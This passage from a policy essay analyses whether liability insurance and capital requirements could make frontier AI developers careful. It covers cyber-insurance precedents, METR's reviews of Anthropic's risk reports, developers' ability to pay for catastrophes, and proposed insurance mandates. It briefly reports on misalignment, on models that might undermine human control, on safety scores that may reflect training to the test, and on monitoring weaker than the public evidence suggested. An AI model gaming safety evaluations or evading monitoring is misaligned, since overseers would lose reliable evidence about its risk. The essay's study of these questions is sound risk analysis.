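| 60% | 12.49 | 12.33 | No |
| All | 12.49 | 10.56 | No |

A test is good enough if up to about 56% of careless people pass it, but a careless company may be able to pass a questionnaire almost every time.

#### What defenders of cyber insurers answer

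Trout replies that Schwarcz and Wolff describe the market as it used to be. Insurers now scan their customers' systems continuously for weaknesses, with help from the large cloud companies that host many of those systems. They have also settled on some precautions that they require, including multi-factor authentication and software that watches individual computers for signs of attack. Tech Policy Press also credits nervous insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard.

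Continuous scanning addresses the weakness of an annual questionnaire, and a company cannot pass a scan just by giving good answers. It probably works best for faults that are visible from outside or in a cloud company's records. Neither Trout nor Tech Policy Press compares breaches at insured and uninsured companies, though, so there is better evidence that monitoring has improved than that security has. The think tank CSIS takes a harsher view. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, it writes that the cyber market took about 20 years to mature and never built the infrastructure for verification.

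Trout also argues that premiums based on crude measures such as revenue and industry do some good. Cyber insurance is profitable, which suggests that these measures predict losses fairly well on average. Premiums that rise as a company does more business also give it a reason not to expand a risky activity too far.

The models support this argument, since required insurance discourages activity that is not worth its risks even when insurers cannot observe how careful anyone is. But in that case it does not make anyone more careful, which is what Schwarcz and Wolff mean by improving security, so both sides could be right. The benefit of crude pricing also depends on whether revenue rises with the danger. An AI company might take its largest risks while training a model or using it internally, before the model has earned anything.

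#### Avoiding liability instead of harm

A liability insurer loses money when its customers have to pay damages, not whenever they cause harm. Trout describes how, after a breach, some cyber insurers hired lawyers to keep outside investigators from sharing their findings with the company, because a written account might help people who sued. The company then learned less about how to prevent the next breach. Schwarcz and Wolff add that insurers may avoid collecting detailed data on incidents for the same reason. This problem does not arise in the models, because injurers there always pay for the harm they cause, up to the limit of their assets and coverage.

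Trout proposes requiring companies to disclose incidents and making them liable without proof of fault, so that there is less to litigate. Nuclear law already does some of this. After an accident that the NRC declares extraordinary, victims need only prove that they suffered a loss and that radioactive material from the plant caused it.

Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that governments should regulate safety directly instead of waiting for insurers. The United States did not pass a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents until 2022, a decade after the Homeland Security meeting.

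### Which insurers watch most closely

Trout's comparison of past catastrophes suggests that insurers price rare disasters fairly well when they know they are covering them, and badly when they do not. Terrorism is the standard example of a risk they covered without knowing it. Insurers lost $32.5 billion in the attacks of September 11, 2001, then limited their coverage or left the market. Construction projects stalled because banks would not lend without insurance, and the government had to intervene.

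The nuclear case supports the first half of this finding less firmly than Trout suggests, because it is unclear what the insurers' estimate measured. The second half is easier to accept, since an insurer that has not thought of a risk cannot charge for it or ask customers to prevent it.

Large, rare losses can also give insurers a stronger reason to monitor. An insurer with thousands of small, independent claims can predict its total costs without knowing much about any one customer. An insurer that covers a handful of possible catastrophes cannot rely on averages, so it has to study each customer and each way an accident could happen.

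Whether an insurer monitors precautions may depend on competition. Monitoring is expensive, and Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers competing for customers in a fast-growing market to skip it. Customers might also prefer the insurer that asks the fewest questions. If one insurer pays for research that makes everyone safer, its rivals benefit too. Trout compares this to a fire insurer that covers a whole neighborhood, which gains from stopping a fire that would spread, while each homeowner thinks mainly of one house.

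*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* therefore favors a single specialised insurer for the major AI developers, ideally a mutual. Members of a mutual pay for each other's accidents, so each has a reason to insist that the others be careful, and no one member controls the board. Trout believes mutuals have the best history of combining close oversight with sound finances. The main example is the nuclear industry, which may be an unusually favorable case. Its plants do similar things with well-understood equipment, and a regulator inspects them all. Its mutual also insures the plant owners' property, which they would want to protect anyway.

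A single insurer that was not a mutual would also face no price competition, so it could charge well above the expected payout and prevent some worthwhile activity.

### What an insurer could see at an AI developer

Some of an AI developer's precautions are no harder to check than a company's login system. Schwarcz and Wolff cite a 2025 IBM survey in which 13% of companies reported a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of those lacked controls on who could use it. They take this as a sign of how poor AI security is, but an insurer could require such controls before issuing a policy. (The figures don't show how many companies without a breach lacked them too, so they can't show how much the controls would help.)

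An insurer could also red-team the models, which means trying to get them to do something harmful, such as helping with a cyberattack. Trout notes that this is far cheaper than stress-testing a nuclear plant, and that an insurer can repeat it whenever the model changes. A California transparency law signed in September 2025 requires large AI companies to report their risks and safeguards. But the law limits fines to $1 million (Schwarcz and Wolff 2025, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*), so fines alone give a large developer little reason to be thorough.

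Tests are less useful for assessing the risk that people could lose control of an AI system. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on tests of good behavior, but their training may have only taught the models to do well on those tests. If so, an insurer could not use the scores to distinguish careful developers from careless ones.

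#### An outside review of Anthropic

The best evidence on what an outsider could learn comes from work in 2026 by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, on Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In October METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic had stated that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low.

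The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples in the internal version also led them to think that Anthropic monitored its models less well than the public evidence suggested.

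The review would give an insurer some support for a low premium in 2026, but little basis for a discount that rewards precautions, since the low risk did not come from precautions. If the next model is more capable, the main reason for the low premium disappears, and the insurer would have to judge the safeguards. The internal examples also show why access matters, because an insurer that saw only the public report would have rated Anthropic's monitoring more highly than the reviewers did.

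#### What fuller access added

Anthropic soon gave METR much more access. On October 15, 2026, it announced that it had begun to give six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, along with company hardware and a place to work. According to 春夏冬 (2026), who reported the announcement for a Japanese news site, Anthropic has no veto over METR's published risk analysis but kept the right to redact non-public information.

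Two publications followed on November 5. One, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), concerns the danger that AI will speed up AI research faster than people can manage. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but it thought those models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

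An insurance policy could, for example, require stronger safeguards once a model crosses such a threshold. But even with a private version of the report and extensive internal data, METR found only that a crossing was plausible. An insurer and a developer could easily disagree about whether the requirement applied, and a court would have no simple way to decide.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Much of the non-public evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and Anthropic's own researchers were very unsure what it meant. In such a case, an insurer that could see everything the developer sees would still not know what premium to charge.

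Insurers would also have difficulty keeping up with new models. METR's findings about the July 15 models appeared nearly four months later. An insurer that sets its premium once a year would spend most of the year covering models it had not assessed when it set the price, so it would need something closer to the continuous monitoring that cyber insurers have begun to use.

Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious problem for a mutual, because its owners would be the competitors from whom Anthropic wanted to keep the information. A mutual could employ independent staff who were not allowed to tell the members what they saw, but the members would then have to pay for each other's accidents largely on trust.

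An insurer would have some advantages over METR because it could raise the premium or refuse coverage, and it would lose its own money if it judged wrongly. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, prefers insurers to auditors chosen by the developers because insurers have money at stake. This gives an insurer a motive to look harder, but the insurer would still lack the necessary methods of measurement.

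### AI coverage in 2026

Insurers already cover a good deal of AI risk unintentionally, because a general liability policy that does not mention AI may still cover injuries caused by an AI system. Insurers call this "silent" coverage. Sharkey and Abraham, in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, regard it as a reason not to worry much about whether AI is insurable. They expect policies that cover AI explicitly to grow as cyber insurance did, which is now a $16.5 billion business in the United States alone. This view is compatible with Abraham's doubts about insurers as regulators, since insurers can pay claims reliably and still do little to prevent injuries.

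Silent coverage does the least for safety, because the insurer has neither set a price for the risk nor asked about precautions. Some insurers have responded by excluding AI from their ordinary policies, which at least makes the gap in coverage visible and creates demand for specialist policies. Trout reports that by January 2026, start-ups including the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, Armilla AI, Testudo and Vouch were competing to offer such coverage or help insurers price it.

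These firms mostly serve companies that sell AI products to other businesses. The buyers cannot easily judge a new product, so a warranty or a safety certificate backed by insurance helps the seller win their trust. Sellers therefore have a commercial reason to allow audits, like the firms in Shavell's analysis that prove their wealth to customers. A few insurers have for years sold a narrower policy that pays out if an AI system performs worse than promised. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers can price such policies for systems that have been in use for some time, but note that they don't cover the broader safety risks.

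CSIS is more pessimistic about the market as a whole. It cites a 2025 assessment in which the Geneva Association, an insurance research group, measured generative AI against nine standard criteria for an insurable risk. Generative AI failed three and was under strain on five. CSIS considers the most basic problem to be that insurers cannot see which models their customers use, what they use them for, or whether the controls they describe exist.

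Many businesses also rely on the same few AI models, so one fault could produce claims from a large share of an insurer's customers at once, as a flaw in Windows could. Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to respond as they did to cyber risk, by excluding some catastrophes and capping the total coverage they sell.

The largest developers already face such limits. According to Trout, OpenAI and Anthropic could not buy as much insurance as they needed even for the multibillion-dollar lawsuits they faced, which concerned far smaller harms than the catastrophes experts warn about. Trout expects large AI companies to respond by insuring themselves through captives, subsidiaries that insure their parent company, as Google and Microsoft already do. A captive could observe a developer's precautions better than any outside insurer. But the parent owns the captive, so a higher premium for carelessness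 would cost the parent nothing overall.

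## Whether frontier AI developers could pay for a catastrophe

A captive insurer can pay victims only from its parent's money, so a developer that insures itself through one doesn't increase the amount victims can collect. By late 2026 the richest developers could pay for an accident that cost $20 billion, but none could pay more than a few percent of the cost of a disaster on the scale of COVID-19.

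### The $20 billion test

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout asked whether each major developer could pay $20 billion in damages. The figure is roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company, not a forecast of the harm AI might do, which Trout preferred not to guess. The largest policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, have limits in the low billions. Some companies hold several of these policies, but Trout found none with more than about $20 billion in total coverage.

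The limit is low compared with the size of the industry. Trout estimates that American property and casualty insurers have promised $30 trillion to $45 trillion of coverage, while their surplus, the capital they hold beyond what they expect to owe, is about $1.1 trillion. They can promise so much because they do not expect every policy to pay out at once, but spreading risk across policies does not help them pay a single huge claim.

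Trout's figures mostly date from 2024 and the first half of 2025:

| Developer | Finances | Could it pay $20 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon | Net assets and revenue each in the hundreds of billions | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2024 revenue of $3.7 billion, loss of about $5 billion | Uncertain |
| Anthropic | Revenue of about $2 billion a year | Only if it could raise more money |
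| xAI | Revenue of about $100 million a year, but backed by Elon Musk | More likely than other start-ups |
| Mistral, Cohere, Imbue | Revenue from under $10 million to about $100 million a year | No |

Trout concluded that developers take too little care mainly because of factors other than inability to pay, especially the race for market share. The conclusion surprised Trout, whose earlier work had treated inability to pay as the main cause.

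The entry for xAI probably overstates what the company could pay. It relies partly on Musk's personal fortune, then about $374 billion, but limited liability normally protects an owner's other wealth from claims by a company's victims. SpaceX has since bought xAI (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026). That helps victims only if SpaceX runs the AI business itself or agrees to cover its liabilities, because a parent company is not normally liable for its subsidiary's debts.

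### Anthropic's finances in late 2026

Anthropic's finances have changed the most. Its revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The company had raised $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which reviews the registration statement that Anthropic filed in October before selling shares to the public. Among companies other than banks, only Google and Berkshire Hathaway held more cash at the end of June (Williams, 2026, *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*).

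Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, but Mowshowitz explains that nearly all of it came from revaluing notes that convert into shares. The notes rose in value as the company did, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss even though it doesn't reduce the cash available to pay damages.

The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) that the base offering in November was 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion. Existing shareholders could sell shares in it too, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company receives nothing from their sales. The offering therefore raised Anthropic's cash to at most about $212 billion, before subtracting fees and whatever it had spent in the meantime.

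Trout thought that, for at least the next few years, a sudden $20 billion bill would probably bankrupt the start-ups, except possibly Anthropic. Anthropic could now easily survive such a bill. Trout also expected start-ups to end up either very judgment-proof or not judgment-proof at all, and Anthropic's rise fits that prediction well.

#### Other claims on the same money

Not all of a developer's cash is available to victims. As of its November filing, Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, almost all for computing, which it must pay over roughly two decades. That is about 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue.

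If a disaster put Anthropic out of business, its suppliers could claim for the broken contracts, and victims would generally have to share the company's cash with them. Suppose victims were owed $200 billion and the company had $131 billion. Without other claims, victims would recover 66% of their losses. If suppliers claimed the full $895.4 billion and everyone received the same share, victims would recover 12%. Suppliers would lose less than that, because they could rent the computers to someone else and some contracts are easy to cancel. For example, Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* says either side can end a $1.25 billion-a-month contract with SpaceX on 90 days' notice. If suppliers lost a fifth of the total, victims would recover 35%.

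Victims could not seize much of the computing equipment either. According to Cape Fear Advisors, a separate company bought Google chips and leases them to Anthropic. The leasing company has about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. Anthropic does not own the chips, and the lenders would have a claim on them before victims did. New York's taxi owners left accident victims in a similar position when they borrowed against their medallions.

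#### Anthropic's insurance

Anthropic told investors that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for an AI-related disaster (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026). It added that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026).

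Companies have a legal reason to list every possible danger in an IPO filing, so these warnings do not show how large the gap is. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports a more informative detail from the same filing, that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The settlement was less than a tenth of the $20 billion in Trout's test. It concerned pirated books, not an accident, so insurers may have objected to the kind of claim rather than its size. Even so, $20 billion is what insurers might cover for a well-understood industry, and an AI developer in 2026 could probably buy much less.

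Anthropic also disclosed that some of its indemnities, which are promises to pay someone else's losses or legal costs, have no upper limit. After a disaster, the holders of those indemnities could join other creditors in competing with victims for the same cash.

### OpenAI, start-ups and open-weight models

Outsiders cannot repeat this exercise for OpenAI with the same confidence, because the registration statement it had filed by June 2026 was confidential (PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026)). In late October, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put its share offering in the following year. Until then, outsiders must rely on older figures such as those in Trout's article, which show only that OpenAI was spending heavily and had investors willing to cover its losses. OpenAI may well hold more than $20 billion, but cash that it needs to cover operating losses gives victims little security.

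Small developers would still fail the test unless their finances have improved enormously. By Trout's figures, Mistral's revenue was about $30 million a year and investors valued the company at about $6 billion. Insurance could in principle fill the gap, but the premium could exceed a small developer's revenue. If the chance of a $20 billion accident were 0.1% a year, a fair premium would be $20 million, two thirds of Mistral's revenue. At 1%, it would be $200 million.

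Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can download and run the models. These developers range from very rich to quite poor. In October 2026, The Next Web reported that Mistral had released the weights of a trillion-parameter model called Large 4. Amazon, which could easily pay $20 billion, released the weights of its Ergo model in December, as The Rundown AI reported.

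Releasing a model's weights can increase the harm a developer might cause without changing the assets it has to pay for that harm. The developer may earn nothing from copies that other people run, and it cannot recall them if they turn out to be dangerous. People who misuse a copy are also likely to be judgment-proof. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and victims in other countries who win a judgment against such a company might have trouble collecting it.

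### Why market value would not pay victims

Anthropic's cash is small compared with its market value, which was roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading. That value would cover almost any accident if victims could draw on it, but it depends on the profits investors expect, and they would expect lower profits after a catastrophe.

A company can turn its market value into cash by selling new shares. In the largest offering on record, Anthropic sold about 5% of itself and raised $81 billion. To raise $200 billion, it would have to sell about two and a half times as much stock, and do so just after a disaster.

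Investors would buy new shares only if the surviving business were worth more than the company owes. Suppose Anthropic owes $200 billion and its surviving business, including cash, is worth $500 billion before it pays. New investors could supply the $200 billion in exchange for 40% of the company, and the company could pay victims in full. If the surviving business is worth only $150 billion, nobody will invest, because the first $50 billion of new money would go to victims without raising the value of the shares. Victims could at best take over the company and recover three quarters of what it owes them.

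The drop could be steep because an AI developer owns few assets that keep their value in a crisis. Trout notes that start-ups' assets are mostly software, brands and the knowledge of their staff. These are hard to sell after a bankruptcy, and California law lets employees leave for a competitor. Customers might leave too, and a government might order the company to shut down its models. Anthropic's share price has swung widely even without a disaster. Fortune reported that it fell below the offer price within a week and was about 45% above it by December 4.

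Market value still matters for deterrence, because shareholders would lose it in a disaster that destroyed the company, even if victims received almost none of it. Trout criticises the basic judgment-proof model for ignoring this loss and counting only what a company owns today. A developer worth $1.75 trillion therefore has much more reason to avoid catastrophe than its bank balance alone would give it. But once a disaster is big enough to destroy the company, shareholders lose the same amount however many people it hurts, so the fear of losing the company gives them no reason to limit the damage further.

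### Harms far above $20 billion

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman 2025) argues from the cost of two past disasters that no single frontier AI developer could pay for a catastrophe, and proposes making the other developers cover the shortfall. Hurricane Katrina caused an estimated $125 billion of damage, and someone could use AI to attack infrastructure on a larger scale. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and AI might help someone release a more dangerous virus.

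Anthropic could now pay for damage on the scale of Hurricane Katrina, at least on paper. The table shows what share of three harms of different sizes various companies could pay for. These shares are upper limits because they leave out all other claims on the companies' money. The $300 billion figure for a large technology company is a rough stand-in for Trout's "hundreds of billions".

| Who pays | Money available | Share of $20 billion | Share of $200 billion | Share of $16 trillion |
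|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon | $300 billion | 100% | 100% | 1.9% |
| Anthropic, with the most it could have raised in November | $212 billion | 100% | 100% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic, before the offering | $131 billion | 100% | 66% | 0.8% |
| OpenAI, for each $10 billion it could pay | $10 billion | 50% | 5% | 0.06% |
| A small start-up | $1 billion | 5% | 0.5% | 0.006% |
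| Insurers, at Trout's limit | $20 billion | 100% | 10% | 0.1% |

Small firms, and perhaps OpenAI, could not pay $20 billion in damages in full. If damages reached $16 trillion, even the largest developers could not pay them, and the entire surplus of American property and casualty insurers would cover only 7%.

A developer might owe much less than the $16 trillion that the pandemic is estimated to have cost society. American courts often refuse to compensate people for purely financial losses, and victims would have to prove that the developer's model had caused the outbreak. Lower liability would make the developer look more solvent, but the disaster would be just as large and the developer would have even less reason to prevent it.

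In the basic model, a developer that could lose $131 billion and cause $16 trillion of harm would stop adding precautions when another dollar would still prevent $122 of expected harm. If shareholders count the company's whole $1.75 trillion market value as at stake, the figure falls to about $9. Even then, a company that cared only about its shareholders would reject precautions that were well worth their cost.

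Buying $20 billion of insurance on top of the $131 billion would reduce the $122 only to about $106, even if the insurer could observe every precaution. For a start-up with $1 billion, the same policy would reduce the corresponding figure from $16,000 to about $760. Insurance therefore changes small developers' incentives much more than large ones', provided the small developers can afford it.

Trout's choice of $20 billion makes sense for judging what commercial insurance could add, because a law cannot usefully require more coverage than insurers will sell. It is less useful for judging how much inability to pay weakens deterrence, since the harms that worry people most are far larger. Trout's ranking of inability to pay below other problems therefore holds only for accidents that cause about $20 billion in harm. Liability has no direct use against human extinction, because nobody would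 be left to sue, but Trout hopes that precautions against smaller catastrophes would also make extinction less likely.

### Whether managers would act differently with more at stake

Trout has another argument for ranking inability to pay below the race for market share. He doubts that Sam Altman and Elon Musk, the chief executives of OpenAI and xAI, would act much differently if a law required their companies to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash at all times in case of an accident. They appear to believe that whoever builds the most powerful AI first may decide humanity's future, and a legal reserve seems trivial by comparison.

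Trout is probably right about the executives, but the example does not show that money has no effect on them. Suppose a developer could earn $1 billion by skipping a safety test and releasing its model a month early. Skipping the test would add 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that causes $2 trillion of harm. The added expected harm is $2 billion, so the company should run the test.

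| What the company loses in a disaster | Expected loss from skipping the test | Does it run the test? |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $20 million | No |
| $80 billion | $80 million | No |
| $131 billion | $131 million | No |
| $1.75 trillion | $1.75 billion | Yes |
| $2 trillion, the full harm | $2 billion | Yes |

A manager who cared only about money would ignore both the $20 billion and $80 billion reserves because they are too small to change the decision. The judgment-proof model would therefore also predict Trout's example.

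The race creates a separate problem, because developers able to pay for all the harm they cause would still be rewarded for overtaking each other. Suppose the early release earns $5 billion, but $4.5 billion of that is business taken from competitors. Society gains only $0.5 billion and bears $2 billion of expected harm. Even if the developer had to pay for all the harm, it would still skip the test, because it would expect to come out $3 billion ahead.

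Some evidence suggests that competition between AI developers discourages caution. Trout cites reports that leading developers rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or finished them after releasing the model. Trout also cites OpenAI's decision to disband the team that worked on controlling superhuman AI. 70% of machine learning researchers in one survey wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Musk has said that he held back on AI for years, then decided that it would happen with or without him (Friedman). Anthropic told investors that delaying a release for more safety testing could hurt its competitive position. This evidence does not show whether competition matters more than inability to pay, because a company that could not pay for a disaster would have a reason to rush its tests even without competitors.

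The two problems also make each other worse. A start-up that is running out of money may fear falling behind its competitors more than it fears a lawsuit, because losing its investors would put it out of business just as surely and is far more likely. Such a company is also the least able to pay victims.

The incentives of investors and lenders matter too, because managers need their money to keep competing. Someone who bought Anthropic shares at $83 can lose at most $83 a share, whether a disaster costs $200 billion or $16 trillion. If that investor had to bear part of the larger loss, they would demand a higher return from a careless developer or refuse to fund it. Lenders' losses are also limited. Broadcom could lose up to $29 billion on its guarantee if Anthropic stopped paying for its leased chips, so it has good reason to care whether Anthropic survives, but little financial reason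 to care how much further harm a disaster does.

Investors' influence is also limited. Anthropic's founders control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder decisions through a special share that carries no right to profits, and a trust with no financial interest in the company generally elects most of the board. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also weigh its shareholders' interests against those of the people its conduct affects. Its directors can therefore spend more on safety than shareholders would like. But shareholders who wanted more caution could not force it by voting. They would have to sell their shares or refuse to buy new ones, which would matter most when the company needed to raise more money.

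## Capital and insurance requirements proposed for AI developers

Most proposals to make AI developers provide for disasters in advance rely on insurance or something similar. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* and Weil would require developers to buy liability insurance. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) would have investors put up the money. For harm too large to insure, Friedman would make other developers pay, while Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) would have the government pay and charge developers a fee beforehand. None of these works proposes a simple minimum capital requirement.

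| Proposal | Who must comply | Sum | Who watches the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, deep insurance mandate | A few developers at the frontier | About $2 billion of coverage or more | One specialized insurer, ideally a mutual |
| Insurance before training or release | Developers of advanced AI | A minimum set by the government, within what private capital can pay | Insurers, or evaluators they hire |
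| Catastrophe bonds | Frontier developers | $350 million to $500 million at first, for five developers together | Independent auditors |
| Shared residual liability | All frontier developers | Whatever the responsible developer cannot pay | The other developers |
| Government indemnity | Developers that use more than a set amount of computing power | A fee that depends on the estimated risk | Experts who answer a yearly survey |

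### A small policy or a large one

Trout compares two ways to write an insurance mandate. Under the first, many developers and the businesses that use their models must carry about $100 million of coverage for all kinds of harm. Insurers would probably sell these policies, but they would exclude catastrophes if the law allowed it. They would also do little research on the risk, because they could sell small policies and adjust their prices as claims came in. The largest developers would insure themselves through captives, which are insurance companies they own.

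Under the second, which Trout prefers, only a few frontier developers must insure, and only against named catastrophes such as biological attacks or the failure of critical infrastructure. They need at least about $2 billion of coverage from an insurer with a high financial-strength rating, and a captive insurer does not qualify.

An insurer has more reason to monitor a developer under a larger policy because the insurer has more to lose. Suppose an inspection costs $1 million and leads to precautions that cut the chance of a disaster by 0.1 percentage points. An insurer with a $2 billion policy would pay for the inspection because it saves $2 million in expected claims, but an insurer with a $100 million policy would not, because it saves only $100,000.

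However, nobody sells the larger policy. Trout concludes from conversations with insurers that a few might offer several hundred million dollars of coverage for 6% to 10% of the limit per year, compared with 0.05% to 0.5% for typical cyber policies. Trout expects that insurers would not offer much more than $500 million.

The mandate could therefore halt frontier development unless a new insurer were created alongside it. Trout would first encourage developers to form a mutual, which would return any surplus to its members and could borrow their engineers. If they did not, the government could make insurance companies cover the risk together through a joint underwriting association, probably at a higher price. Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026) argue in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* that a mutual would also enforce standards, review incidents and pool safety research.

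A mutual insurer could give rich developers power over their smaller competitors. Trout notes that American insurers are exempt from much of antitrust law but not from its rules against boycotts, so a mutual could not arbitrarily refuse a developer. It could still charge more than a small developer could pay. As one remedy, Trout suggests tying the required coverage to a developer's level of activity.

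Shavell's analysis implies that this mandate works best if the insurer can observe how much care the developer takes. In his main model, people with enough assets need no insurance. Trout wants rich developers to insure too, because being able to pay for a disaster does not stop them from racing for market share or underestimating rare dangers.

Insurers might protect themselves by lobbying against liability instead of preventing harm. Trout answers that victims' lawyers lobby on the other side, and cites a study of American tort reforms in the 1970s and 1980s that found little sign that insurers had influenced them. Trout is more worried that governments will fail to build their own expertise if insurers seem to be doing the job.

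### Insurers instead of hired evaluators

Weil first proposed an insurance requirement in a 2024 law review article. According to its summary, *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, the required coverage would increase with a system's dangerous capabilities. Regulators would consider the expected capabilities before training and the measured ones before release. A developer could proceed only if it persuaded an insurer to sell it a policy it could afford. The insurer would add a more cautious decision maker, which would help most if the developer's leaders underestimated the risk.

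To set the requirement, regulators would have to estimate the most harm a system was likely to cause. Weil acknowledges in *Your AI Breaks It?* that this would probably require better evaluation methods. Requiring full coverage for a very large harm would also stop development, since no insurer could provide it. In 2026 Weil limits the requirement to the "insurable layer", meaning harm that private capital can pay for, but does not name a sum.

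The 2026 article is mainly about who should judge whether a developer is safe. Several bills would give this job to independent verification organizations, private bodies that the government licenses but that developers choose and pay. Weil compares them to credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which competed for business from the firms whose securities they rated. A verification organization can attract developers by being lenient, whereas an insurer that did so would have to pay the resulting claims. The insurer could hire the same experts and would have a reason to keep checking the developer throughout the policy. A new frontier training run or a decision to publish a model's weights would trigger a new assessment.

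Weil's main precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical equipment in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, as AI developers would pay their evaluators. Weil thinks this works because the products usually endanger the people who buy them, so buyers want strict tests. Much of the harm from AI would fall on strangers rather than customers, so customers would have little reason to prefer a developer with a strict evaluator. Shavell's analysis of firms that harm strangers supports this distinction.

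The argument is persuasive for harm that the insurer would pay for. But an insurer with $500 million at stake in a disaster that costs $200 billion would bear only 0.25% of the loss. Weil accepts that insurers, too, are judgment-proof against the most extreme risks. Weil would therefore require them to disclose their assessments, hold them liable for false assessments and keep some public oversight. That oversight would require some of the technical expertise that Weil hopes the government can do without.

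Insurers would also have to tell careful developers from careless ones, which METR found hard even with extensive access. Weil expects insurers to charge more when a developer is difficult to assess, which would give developers a reason to be open. This would work when a developer is hiding something that an insurer could understand. If nobody knows how to measure the risk, every developer would pay the surcharge and none could reduce it by being more careful.

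### What the insurance would cover

Liability insurance pays only when the policyholder is legally liable. In comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) warned that an insurance requirement would do little if courts did not hold developers liable. Suppose a developer has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $20 billion disaster. A fair annual premium for full coverage is $20 million if courts would always hold the developer liable, but only $4 million if they would do so one time in five. Any discount for precautions shrinks in the same proportion.

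*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) recommends strict liability for AI catastrophes, as in nuclear law. Only the developer would be liable, so insurers would not have to set aside capacity for every business that used the model. To keep premiums affordable, Trout would also cap liability, though well above what a developer could pay. Trout suggests that a cap far above $200 billion would reduce developers' activity without making them more careful.

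In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil rejects caps of this kind because they suit a law meant to compensate victims, not one meant to prevent catastrophes. The basic model supports this objection. With a $200 billion cap and a possible harm of $16 trillion, even a developer rich enough to pay for all the harm would stop adding precautions when another dollar spent on them would still prevent $80 of expected harm. The cap would not reduce precautions by a developer with less than $200 billion, and every AI start-up had less than that in 2024. It would matter more in late 2026, when the richest developers may have more.

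These proposals mostly leave out the cost of duplicate insurance under strict liability. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, points out that many victims already have health insurance or other coverage. If developers insure against the same injuries, society pays for two policies, and customers pay for the second through higher prices.

For example, suppose a product causes $100 of expected injuries per customer, all covered by health insurance. If a liability insurer adds 30% for its expenses, insuring the same injuries again raises the product's price by $130. Customers who can keep both insurance payments get $100 of this back on average, so they lose $30. Strict liability then helps them only if it brings safety improvements worth more than $30 to them.

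In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue favors liability without fault for physical injuries. Health and disability insurers do not charge people more for using dangerous AI products, so users have no financial reason to avoid them. Liability would add the cost of injuries to the product's price.

Geistfeld's objection applies better to a broad mandate that covers frequent, ordinary injuries than to Trout's narrow one. A catastrophe could hurt many people who never bought the product and whose own insurance gives the developer no reason to be careful. The safety benefit could also be much larger.

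### Capital put up in advance

AI Frontiers suggests that regulators could require frontier AI developers to have a minimum amount of catastrophe bond coverage as a condition of a license. Insurers already use these bonds to cover hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate company, which holds it in safe assets, and they receive a yearly payment. If a defined disaster happens, the money pays for the damage and the investors lose it. Otherwise they eventually get it back.

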